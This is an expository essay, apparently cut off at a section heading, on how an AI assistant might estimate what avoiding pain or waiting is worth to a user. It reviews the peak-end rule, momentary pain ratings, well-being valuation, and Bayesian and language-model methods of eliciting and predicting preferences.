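In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When the students had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. In a second run of the experiment, 24 of 37 did.

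The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, so nobody trying to minimize pain would have picked it. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode mainly by its worst and last moments and largely neglect how long it lasted. They cite an earlier experiment in which people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15) but a lower average of its peak and end (6 against 8).

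Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. Someone could sensibly accept extra pain for a better memory, but the students don't seem to have chosen for that reason, because most of them thought the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall.

The effect also appears in hospitals, though it is smaller. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, studied 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the examination ended with milder discomfort. These patients rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others, a difference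 of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The same trial shows that remembered pain depends on more than the peak and the end. Patients' average pain during the examination correlated more strongly with the remembered rating (0.56) than their peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did, and duration correlated only weakly (0.10). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, reached a similar result from 174 effect sizes. The peak and end together correlated with later judgements (0.58) about as strongly as the plain average did, and duration had almost no effect.

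For ordinary days, the evidence for the peak-end rule is more mixed. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that 1,889 people gave peaks and ends too much weight when looking back on their well-being, but how much depended on the question's wording. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three countries where the time-weighted average of a day's feelings best predicted how people judged the day, and endings mattered little. In *Comparing recalled versus experienced symptoms of breathlessness ratings*, people's memory of one day followed the average, but their memory of a week followed the worst moment. A randomized trial, *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, found that the last moments of an exercise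 test predicted nothing beyond what the peak did.

The finding that people neglect duration is more robust, and it is harder for an assistant to handle because assistants often have to trade money against time. Suppose a user remembers a 30-minute wait and a 90-minute wait as equally bad, and would pay €9 to avoid repeating either. That works out to €18 an hour for the shorter wait and €6 an hour for the longer one.

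Satisfaction scores collected after a booking have the same flaw. An assistant that learned to maximize them could prefer a 90-minute wait ending in a comfortable armchair to a 60-minute wait on a hard chair, even if the user was in pain throughout. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of doctors deliberately doing something similar. A doctor may hope that a less unpleasant memory will make the patient more willing to return for a test that could save their life, but that justification doesn't apply to a longer wait in a clinic's waiting room.

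### Ratings during the day

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by asking about discomfort while it is happening. In ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment. The average rating estimates the discomfort they experienced, and the times of the ratings show when it was worst.

Ho, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time and recollected ratings of pain, mood, and fatigue in older adults*, sent 26 people three short surveys a day for two weeks. On day 15, they asked each person by phone to estimate the average of their own ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, pain averaged 27.9 in the surveys and 36.3 in memory, while fatigue averaged 28.3 in the surveys and 38.8 in memory. If an assistant valued avoiding pain in proportion to its rating, using the remembered average would make that value about 30% too high.

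People whose pain varied more also remembered its average less accurately, with a correlation of 0.78, but this was not true of fatigue. The sample is small, and some figures conflict. One subgroup's average error in recalling pain was reportedly 45.6 points, although the largest error for anyone was 24. There is better evidence that people remember more pain than they report in the moment. In *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Pain in Older Adults*, a study of chronic back pain, remembered average pain was on average half to three-quarters of a point higher than the momentary ratings in each of four weeks.

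People in these studies answer most of the prompts. Ho and colleagues' participants completed 86% of theirs. In *Activity-related pain and sensitization predict within- and between-person pain experience*, 86 people with knee osteoarthritis answered an average of 38.1 out of 42 prompts over two weeks. But they had volunteered for a two-week study, and someone who only wants help with bookings would probably stop answering sooner. Ono, Schneider and colleagues (2019) warn in *What Affects the Completion of Ecological Momentary Assessments in Chronic Pain Research?* that the method can burden patients.

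Frequent questions about pain could also make it worse. *Understanding the biopsychosocial knee osteoarthritis pain experience* found no significant change in pain ratings from the first week of prompts to the second. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group that received no prompts, so it can't rule out an effect that began on the first day.

An assistant could ask fewer questions by covering only the worst moment and the last one. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* lists this as one way to measure experienced utility, but notes that it leaves out much of the experience. It would be a poor choice for the clinic appointment, because a 30-minute wait and a 90-minute wait could get the same score, and three ratings at random moments would be better.

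Even perfect ratings cover only what the user did. A user with a bad knee may report little pain all week because they avoided the stairs, so their low average doesn't show that the stairs would be painless.

### Pricing pain from life satisfaction

A pain rating doesn't measure the monetary value of avoiding pain. Economists have tried to estimate that value without asking people to name it, by comparing how much pain and income affect people's satisfaction with their lives. *The value of health* defines the price of a change in health as the change in income that would leave well-being unchanged.

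A simple version of the model is

satisfaction = constant + β × ln(income) − γ × pain,

where pain is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. The logarithm means that an extra €1,000 matters less to people who already have a lot. Someone with income *Y* who develops pain loses γ points of satisfaction. The extra income that would make up for this is

ΔY = Y × (e^(γ/β) − 1).

The income coefficient, β, strongly affects the answer. For example, a person might have an income of €30,000 and pain that lowers their satisfaction by 0.3 points.

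| Income coefficient (β) | Compensation per year | Compensation per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | €10,500 | €29 |
| 0.5 | €24,700 | €68 |
| 0.25 | €69,600 | €191 |

The harm from pain is the same in every row. Only the estimated benefit of money changes, and halving it more than doubles the price of the pain. A small money weight causes the same problem in choice experiments, but here the exponential makes it worse.

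β is hard to estimate. Cheerful people may find it easier to earn more, which would make money look more beneficial than it is. On the other hand, higher salaries often come with longer hours, and people misreport their incomes. Both would make the estimate of β too small and the price of pain too high.

*Valuing pain using the subjective well-being method* (2020) tried to address these problems using four waves of an American survey of people aged 50 and over, from 2008 to 2014. It compared the same people at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament, and let the trade-off between pain and income vary by income group. Some of its models also used an instrument, a variable meant to isolate changes in income that satisfaction did not cause. The paper valued avoiding pain at $56 to $145 a day, with higher values for more severe pain. Earlier estimates were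 higher, possibly because the highest incomes and a biased income coefficient inflated them.

Over 16 waking hours, that is about $3.50 to $9 an hour. These figures aren't directly comparable to the example user's €11, because they describe lasting pain in a whole population and depend on a particular survey question. *Putting Different Price Tags on the Same Health Condition* (2011) argues that the choice of well-being measure changes the price. The price also depends on whether the person is compensated for the pain or pays to be rid of it. With β at 0.5, the person in the table would need €68 a day to make up for the pain but could pay only about €37 a day to be rid of it before being worse off. That gap comes entirely from the curve for income, without any loss aversion.

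An assistant could not run this analysis on one user, because their income might change only twice in five years, and their job, hours and perhaps city would change at the same time.

### Living with a condition and imagining it

Most value sets come from members of the public who imagine being ill. *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) instead used postal surveys in which about 45,000 people valued their own current health through a ten-year time trade-off. They also described their health on an older version of the EQ-5D with three levels per area.

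In the resulting table, moderate pain or discomfort lowers utility by 0.035. Severe pain lowers it by 0.134, including a deduction that applies once if any problem is severe. Severe anxiety or depression lowers it by 0.251. Almost every problem, except with usual activities, counts for less than in the British table from the 1990s. The worst possible state has a value of about 0.34, compared with −0.567 for the worst state in the current British table.

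Part of that last difference comes from the method. The Swedish question could not record a value below zero, the two questionnaires have different levels, and people in the worst health may not return a postal survey. Only 50 respondents reported severe problems with mobility. But Burström and colleagues cite several other studies in which people who had a condition valued it more highly than people who imagined it did, especially when it was severe.

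One reason is that people imagining a bad knee focus on the knee and overlook the lunches, work and grandchildren that would also occupy their thoughts. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion. People with a bad knee also adapt, by learning which movements to avoid, moving to a ground-floor flat or swapping tennis for swimming. They may also lower their standards, so that "full health" comes to mean good health for a 75-year-old with arthritis. They would then report better health without feeling any better.

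Health economists disagree about whether adaptation should count. Those in favour argue that people with a condition know most about it, and that if they have found a way to live well, a table that ignores this is inaccurate. Sweden's reimbursement agency took this side in its 2003 guidelines. Opponents reply that the public pays for health care and may need any part of it, so the table should use the public's values. They also object that adaptation can hide a loss. If a woman has given up walking to the shops and no longer misses it, her answers would undervalue a treatment that let her walk there again.

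The argument about who pays does not apply when an assistant is spending the user's own money, so the case for relying on the user's experience is strong. But the user's answers may still hide losses. An assistant that learned from a resigned user's answers might never suggest a taxi to the shops, because the user had stopped asking to go.

Adaptation to one situation may also not carry over to another. A user who has adapted to moderate knee pain at home, with a footstool and a heat pad, may find an hour in a plastic chair much harder. Someone who hurt their knee yesterday has had no time to adapt, so a price they name today could be out of date in a month, even if the knee is no better.

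### What a declined walk shows

An assistant can learn about a user's behaviour without a survey, because the user's phone already records much of it, including meal orders, cancelled bookings, step counts and offers accepted or refused. But choices depend on what people believe, can afford and notice, as well as on what they prefer.

Suppose a restaurant takes €5 off if customers collect their meal on foot. Ana declines because her knee hurts and she would want €8 to make the walk. Ben would walk for €3 on a dry evening, but he thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and would want another €6 to get wet. He would therefore need 3 + 0.5 × 6 = €6, so he declines too. Chloe has turned off notifications and never sees the offer. The log contains the same entry for all three. On a dry evening, €5 would persuade Ben but not Ana, and no discount would persuade Chloe because she wouldn't see it.

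A refusal is still some evidence of pain, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Say the assistant starts with a 40% probability that the walk would hurt the user too much for €5. A user in that much pain always declines. Any other user misses half of all offers and turns down a fifth of the rest because of rain, so the log shows a refusal 60% of the time. After one refusal, the probability of pain is

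0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 53%.

An assistant that ignored rain and missed messages would have put the figure at 100%. Ten refusals would bring the correct figure to 99%, but only if the causes vary independently from day to day. If the user might be like Chloe, the tenth refusal adds almost no evidence beyond the first nine.

The colonoscopy trial shows how weakly real choices can reflect discomfort. About half of the patients had another colonoscopy during a typical follow-up period of 5.3 years. The strong predictors of returning were having had a colonoscopy before the trial, coming for a follow-up examination and getting an abnormal result. The pain patients recorded during the examination did not significantly predict whether they returned. If an assistant had taken a second booking as a sign that the first colonoscopy was bearable, it would have misread many people who went back because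 a doctor had found polyps.

Remembered pain did predict whether patients returned for another colonoscopy. Of those who ranked the procedure as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% had another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. So errors in memory can affect later choices, as they did with the cold water. The gentler ending had at most a modest effect on return rates, which were 53% with it and 48% without. That difference could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history and findings.

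### Habit, money and the assistant's own influence

A user who orders the same lunch at 12:30 every day may never have considered whether they would wait until 1:30 to save €4, so an assistant can infer little from the habit about how much they mind hunger. It can learn more when the user breaks the habit, for example by paying extra for faster delivery after missing breakfast.

Lack of money can make a user in severe pain look indifferent to it. A user with €6 left until Friday can't buy an €8 seat upgrade, however much their back hurts. Turning it down is a good guide to what they would want the assistant to do on Thursday, but not on Saturday, after they have been paid.

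The most troublesome records are those the assistant has influenced. If it preselects the later appointment and the user taps "confirm", the log records a choice to wait, though the user may only have accepted the default. If the assistant then offers more late appointments because of that entry, each new tap appears to confirm that the user is willing to wait.

The user may also never find out about some of the assistant's errors. Suppose the user's indifference point for the later slot is €18, but the assistant believes it is €30. The assistant turns down offers of €20 and €25, and the user never hears about them. If the assistant instead believes the indifference point is €12, it accepts an offer of €15, and the annoyed user is likely to complain or cancel. An assistant that learns only from complaints will therefore correct itself more readily when it has undervalued comfort than when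 it has overvalued it. It can reduce this bias by occasionally showing the user an offer that it would normally refuse.

### What an assistant could collect

A log of past offers is the easiest of these sources to keep. If the user accepted €10 for an hour's wait and refused €6, their price was probably between the two under those conditions. A direct question may give a more precise figure, but the log records choices that had real consequences. If a user says they need €18 but has accepted €10 on three painful afternoons, the assistant has good reason to ask why. For this to work, the log must record which options the user saw, which one was preselected and whether the user or the assistant decided.

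Momentary ratings would add information about timing. A user can say what an hour of moderate pain is worth without realizing that their knee is usually much worse before ten in the morning. A week or two of ratings could reveal this, and the assistant could apply the user's stated price to the right hours. It could then stop asking for ratings until something changed. Asking a question during the wait, for example whether €15 still seems enough, would also test the price before memory alters it.

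Step counts are much less useful for estimating how much a user minds discomfort. A fall in steps could be caused by pain, a deadline, rain or a phone left on a desk. Step counts are in effect health data, so the assistant would need the user's permission to read them. It could then respond to a fall by asking whether the knee is worse, and leave its estimates unchanged until the user answers.

Value sets and life-satisfaction estimates are at best a rough starting point for a user who has not answered any questions yet. The assistant would probably learn more by letting users tap a reason after they refuse an offer. If the choices were "too painful", "bad weather" and "not worth the money", Ben would tap "bad weather", and the assistant could send him the €5 offer again on the next dry evening. Chloe would not see that question either, so the assistant should record an unopened offer as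 unseen, not refused.

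## Language models that question users or predict their choices

When a user taps "too painful", the assistant learns the reason for one refusal, but it has to wait for the user to refuse something first. It could learn faster by choosing its own questions. Adaptive surveys do this with a fixed list of features, and a language model can do it in ordinary conversation. The model can also predict the user's choice from what it already knows about them, without asking.

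### How to choose the next question

Bayesian elicitation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each price or set of weights that the user might have. The program picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. It updates the probabilities when the user replies, then picks another question.

Suppose an hour of moderate pain costs the user either €5 or €25, and the assistant starts with even odds. It asks whether the user would bear the hour for €15. A user with the lower price should say yes and one with the higher price should say no, but people misread questions or answer in a hurry, so assume that 20% of replies are wrong. If the user refuses, the probability of the higher price becomes

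(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant still is, in bits, and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible prices. Even odds between two prices have an entropy of 1 bit, and odds of 80 to 20 have 0.72 bits, so the refusal provided about 0.28 bits of information. A yes would have favored the other price and provided the same amount, so the assistant could have calculated this before asking.

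Another way to calculate the expected information is to start from the reply:

expected information = entropy of the reply − average entropy of the reply once the price is known.

For the €15 question, the expected information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The assistant would learn nothing from offering €30, because both kinds of user should accept it. It would also learn nothing about the price of pain by asking whether the user likes window seats, even if yes and no are equally likely. That reply has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the price of pain wouldn't make it easier to predict, so the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A program that simply chose the question with the least predictable reply could therefore end up asking about window seats.

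If the assistant asks about €15 again, a second refusal raises the probability of the higher price to 94%, while a yes returns it to 50%. The expected information from asking again is only 0.18 bits. These figures, like those for the declined walks, assume independent errors. A user who thought the €15 was a charge would refuse both times, and the assistant would be 94% sure without good reason.

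The result also depends on the prior. If the assistant had started from a survey in which only 10% of people had the higher price, one refusal would raise the probability of that price to 31%, so €5 would still be more likely for someone who had just turned down €15. A second refusal would raise the probability of the higher price to 64%. As in the hierarchical models, information from other people improves estimates for typical users but makes them worse for unusual ones.

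### Interviews with people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 question people about their preferences. They gave each of 388 people one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, and asked others yes-or-no questions or gave them made-up examples to judge. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. After five minutes, everyone judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the conversation or the paragraph.

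The interviews led to better final predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. The yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small for the stolen bread result to be conclusive. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing the paragraph.

Some people also described their own preferences inaccurately in their paragraphs. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, a user who tells an assistant "never make me wait when my knee hurts" may be happy to wait ten minutes for €50.

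Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the Bayesian calculation. Their system, OPEN, divides the work between GPT-4 and a simple statistical model:

- GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by likely importance.
- The program draws a large number of imaginary users, called personas, each with its own weight for every feature. The weights vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
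- The program considers comparisons between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information.
- GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles.
- When the user picks one, personas that would probably have made the same choice count for more. The program then draws new personas that resemble them.

The personas' weights start centred on zero, so OPEN doesn't assume that people like or dislike any feature. This makes sense for celebrity news. For pain, an assistant could ask fewer questions by assuming that the user would rather avoid it and asking only how strongly.

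Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and several alternatives on groups of about 40 people. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from *The New York Times*. OPEN's predictions improved more and sooner than those of the methods that relied on GPT-4 alone.

Two of the comparisons help to explain why. GPT-4 did worse than the statistical model at predicting people's choices from their answers to OPEN's own questions, so it was not making full use of the answers. But the predictions became much worse when people saw the raw lists of features instead of GPT-4's questions, so GPT-4 was useful for communicating with people.

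The participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's weights did. A user may know that pain matters more to them than money without being able to say whether avoiding an hour of it is worth €5 or €25.

Some participants complained about GPT-4's open-ended questions. One felt that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said that it kept asking the same question. People who answered pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote felt at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but rated this coverage much lower after seeing the test articles. An assistant therefore can't assume that it has learned enough just because the user is satisfied with the interview.

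### Interviews with simulated users

The next systems are more ambitious, but their developers tested them on language models playing the part of users. This lets researchers run hundreds of interviews and know each simulated user's true preferences. But a simulated user never gets hungry or loses patience, and may not misread questions the way people do. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well enough to test questions about articles and email addresses, but not questions about stealing bread.

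In *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) used simulated conversations to compare PEBOL, a program that looks for the items a user would like best, with GPT-3.5 working alone. In one conversation, GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a closely related question, and then repeated that question word for word. An assistant that did the same could spend a whole conversation on the user's knee pain and never ask about hunger.

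*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of features with written hypotheses about the user. A hypothesis can be a whole paragraph, such as a description of someone who minds pain mainly on an empty stomach, which a weighted sum of pain and hunger can't express. The language model writes a varied set of hypotheses and some multiple-choice questions, then estimates how a person fitting each hypothesis would answer. The program uses those estimates to calculate how much information each question is expected to provide.

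Choudhury and colleagues mostly tested BED-LLM on the game Twenty Questions. With GPT-4o, it identified 93% of animals, compared with 45% when GPT-4o chose the questions without help. Without the step that discards hypotheses conflicting with earlier answers, success fell to 25%, because the model kept proposing animals that the answers had already ruled out and was too sure of its guesses.

BED-LLM drops a hypothesis if it makes any of the user's answers too unlikely, which could be risky with a real user. In the €15 example, a user whose price is €5 refuses by mistake 20% of the time. If BED-LLM's threshold were above 20%, a single mistaken refusal would rule out the true price. The Bayesian update would leave that price with a probability of 20%, and later answers could raise that probability.

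Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences, which are closer to an assistant's task. They wrote 200 profiles of film tastes and had a language model play each person, answering five questions and then rating ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than an unaided model's, but the advantage was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the least predictable reply gave no improvement over the unaided model, for the same reason that the question about the window seat was a poor one.

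*GUIDE*, by Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), builds on OPEN and adds more kinds of question. It can ask the user to compare two options or two goals, to confirm a rule, or to describe what they want in their own words. A soft rule counts against an option that breaks it, while a hard rule excludes that option. An assistant needs hard rules for a user who takes insulin and must not miss a meal, because even a large weight on hunger would let a high enough payment outweigh the danger.

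GUIDE uses free text to adjust the probabilities by a limited amount. This limit is useful because people exaggerate. Someone who says "My knee is killing me" might still wait an hour for €5, so one such remark should not outweigh several actual choices.

It also measures information differently. OPEN is designed to reduce uncertainty about the weights, while GUIDE is designed to reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the available options. Suppose the user's price for an hour of pain could be €5, €8 or €25. Telling €5 from €8 would make the assistant's estimate more precise but would not help with the €15 offer, because the user would accept it at either price.

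Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on investment advice. They simulated five investors, ran 50 interviews with each, and measured regret, the difference in utility between the best of 75 portfolios and the recommended one. GUIDE's prior came from a national survey of American investors. After one question, its average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, it was 0.038, more than 90% lower than with either of the other methods.

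This comparison favors GUIDE in two ways. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors also had linear utility functions, the form GUIDE assumes. Comparing GUIDE with simpler versions of itself gives better evidence of what helped. Versions without the survey prior or the step that looks for new goals started with a regret above 0.44.

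Mixing question types helped for about the first five questions. After that, GUIDE's recommendations sometimes got worse again, and for two of the investors, a version that asked only pairwise questions ended up with lower regret. GUIDE's advantage over unaided recent models was also less clear. It found its best recommendation faster than they did for two investors and was roughly competitive for the other three. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with real investors to future work.

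### Forty questions about heart transplants

The most thorough recent test on people did not use a language model to ask the questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 members of academic communities what the American system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each question showed two possible results for the whole system, which differed in six measures, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, and the distance hearts travel. Participants chose one result or answered that it was too close to call.

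The program modeled each person's utility as a weighted sum of the six measures. Each answer ruled out some combinations of weights, and the program chose the next question to shrink the remaining set. It stopped after an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74).

Each person then answered ten random questions that the program had not used for learning. The learned weights correctly predicted an average of 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% when answers that were too close to call were excluded. Most errors were on close decisions, as in Schneider and colleagues' online survey. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when predictions also counted as correct if the program had favoured the other option by no more than 0.1 in utility.

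Thirteen participants also explained some of their choices in writing, so the researchers could check whether a language model would find useful information in the explanations that the weights didn't capture. On this group's test questions, predictions from the weights alone were correct 82.3% of the time. The best language model result was 79.2%, from a model given both the explanations and the learned weights. The gap is only four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the weights alone were better. But the explanations didn't noticeably improve the predictions either, even with a model as recent as GPT-6 Luna.

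A weighted sum is a strong assumption, since the effects of pain and hunger may not simply add up. But a program needs some assumption of this kind. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption is that more of each good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of features. An assistant could still give a separate weight to one combination that seems likely to matter, such as pain on an empty stomach.

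They also compared their program with another program that needs close to the fewest possible questions when every answer is correct. In simulations with errors in the answers, their program's estimates were 30% more accurate. As with PAPRIKA, when a program asks fewer questions, each wrong answer affects its estimates more.

Forty questions would be too many for most users of an assistant. People who quit the heart survey did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the results exclude them. The participants were also judging a policy for other people, so the 75.8% may not apply to someone deciding how long to sit with a sore knee.

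### Predicting choices without an interview

An assistant often knows only a few of the user's earlier choices, or none, when an offer arrives. Researchers have tested whether language models can predict people's choices from so little information.

| Choice | Model | Whose choices | Known about each person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | GPT-4 | 50 synthetic patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
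| Kidney offer | GPT-4 | 605 synthetic patients | 1 earlier choice | 75.5% |
| Kidney offer | GPT-4 | 605 synthetic patients | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% |
| Life story | GPT-5.4, direct answer | American adults | nothing | about 66% |
| Life story | GPT-5.4, after reasoning | American adults | nothing | about 68% |

All of these are choices between two options, so guessing would be right about half the time.

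Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues reported the cancer results in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They generated synthetic patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. The treatments differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five earlier choices, barely better than guessing. It rose to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously.

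The same researchers studied kidney offers in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026. They describe the earlier accuracy of about 70% as success in predicting average choices among patients with similar preferences. The new synthetic patients had more varied preferences. Each made six choices between two kidneys, which differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 then predicted one of the patient's choices from some of the others.

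Predicting simulated patients' choices about kidneys is closer to predicting individuals, but knowing more about each patient helped only slightly. Given one of a patient's choices, GPT-4 was right three-quarters of the time, perhaps because most patients would choose a kidney that lasts much longer. Four more choices raised its accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. The simulated choices came from a statistical formula, and real patients' choices may be less regular.

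*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however, reports that showing language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney did little or nothing to help them predict the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82.4% of the time when respondents had to pick a patient, and 76.1% when they could also decline to decide. So the choices contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it. OPEN's statistical model also outperformed GPT-4 on news articles. An assistant would probably do better to pass the user's past choices to a simple model than to paste them into a prompt.

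*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has by far the most human participants of these studies. It analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. Participants read pairs of short biographies that differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs.

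Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, so GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People disagreed partly because their own answers were inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their original choice only 74% of the time.

Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate noise from real differences in preference. They estimate that people answer at random about 30% of the time, that an average of 80% of people truly prefer the same life in each pair, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's choice in 86% to 92% of pairs. A predictor that always knew the majority's preference would therefore match about 71% of individual answers, while one that knew each person's own preference would match about 85%. GPT-5.4 matches 66% to 68%, which is close to the limit for a predictor that knows only what most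 people want.

GPT-5.4 didn't get past that limit when the researchers told it more about each person. They gave it people's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, work, risk and hardship. Neither version meaningfully improved the results, so in this study the model could predict averages but not individuals.

Averages could still provide a useful prior. For length of life and hardship at work, the money values implied by GPT-5.4's direct answers were within 50% of those implied by people's choices. Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose, but its money values then differed from theirs by 50% to 150%, so predicting choices well doesn't guarantee accurate money values. Hardship at work in these stories meant things like stress and irregular hours over a career, so even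 an accurate value for it would be of little use for estimating how much one tiring afternoon matters to someone.

Some researchers want to use much richer personal data to predict the wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early prototype's predictions matched participants' answers 86.7% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the most popular answer would have matched them. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such predictors, which learn from a patient's digital records, are either not needed or not useful.

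An assistant has a similar problem when it relies on a user's emails. It can read what the user would want in exchange for an hour's wait if the user has stated this in an email, but it has little evidence if none of the emails mention discomfort. Unlike an unconscious patient, though, the user can usually answer questions.

### Biases a conversation could add or remove

A language model that asks users about pain and money will get answers with many of the same biases as survey answers. The first amount it mentions may act as an anchor, as starting points did in the time trade-off. A user who has just eaten will undervalue lunch, and answers will depend on whether the question is about paying or being paid.

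Bayesian questioning could make anchoring harder to notice, because the program uses its estimate of the user's price to choose which amount to mention. A high estimate leads to a high first offer. If that offer pulls the user's answer upwards, the program treats the answer as new evidence, although the offer partly caused it.

Leading questions have a similar effect. Suppose the assistant asks, "You'd want at least €20 for that, wouldn't you?" Perhaps 90% of users whose price is €25 would agree, but so would half of those whose price is €5, out of politeness. If the two prices were equally likely beforehand, a yes should raise the probability of the higher one to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. An assistant that treated the yes as a reply to a neutral question would raise it to 80%. The leading question also yields only about 0.15 bits of information on average, roughly half as much as the neutral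 one.

The assistant can still check for anchoring by varying its opening offer, as suggested for the interviews, without losing much information. In the two-price example, any offer between €5 and €25 provides the same 0.28 bits if errors are equally common at every amount, so starting at €10 on one day and €20 on another would lose no information. In practice, people probably make more mistakes when an offer is close to their price, which would make some opening offers slightly less informative than others.

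Conversation may also change what people want. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities from others towards themselves. Participants considered everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit posts, and the comparison group also received AI-written material but had no conversation. If this applies to decisions related to health, a user who has just discussed a sore knee with an assistant might be less willing to take an uncomfortable seat so that a friend can have the better one.

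Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found none. The people GPT-4 had interviewed judged the test cases much like those who had only written a paragraph. However, the researchers compared the share of each group that said yes, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The two studies were also on very different subjects, and neither covered bodily discomfort.

Conversation has a clearer advantage when people misunderstand the question. The personal utility survey could not detect the misreadings that Peasgood and colleagues found. A language model could ask, "So you'd keep the early slot even if waiting saved you €15?" Someone who had thought the €15 was a charge would probably correct the misunderstanding. A follow-up question like this would also help with the two refusals in the earlier example, where repeating the same question made the assistant more confident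 in a mistake.

GUIDE can already ask the user about a conflict when an option that seems to suit them breaks a rule they stated earlier. This would help people like the participant who insisted on .com addresses and then accepted a .edu one. Similarly, a user who says "never book anything before nine" may have meant only work meetings, and would welcome an 8:30 appointment that avoids an hour of pain.

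Follow-up questions can also uncover the reasons behind a price. If a user says they would pay nothing to avoid the wait, the assistant can ask why, which should reveal whether this is a protest answer. Written explanations didn't improve the predictions in the heart study, so free text may be more useful for catching mistakes and missing features than for fine-tuning weights.

Developers can't rely on simulated users to find these biases. In the life-story study, the order of the two stories affected both people and GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the effect went the opposite way from the effect in people and was about five times as strong. When it reasoned first, the effect went the same way as in people and was about 1.7 times as strong. A developer who used such a model to check an interview for order effects could correct a bias that real users don't have. A test of anchoring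 needs real people who receive randomly chosen opening offers and then all make the same real decision.

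## Rules for acting on an uncertain estimate

An assistant will often have to act before it is sure of the user's price, even if it asks good questions. It can accept an offer, decline it or ask again. According to decision theory, it should ask only if it expects the answer to improve the decision enough to justify the burden on the user.

### What an answer is worth

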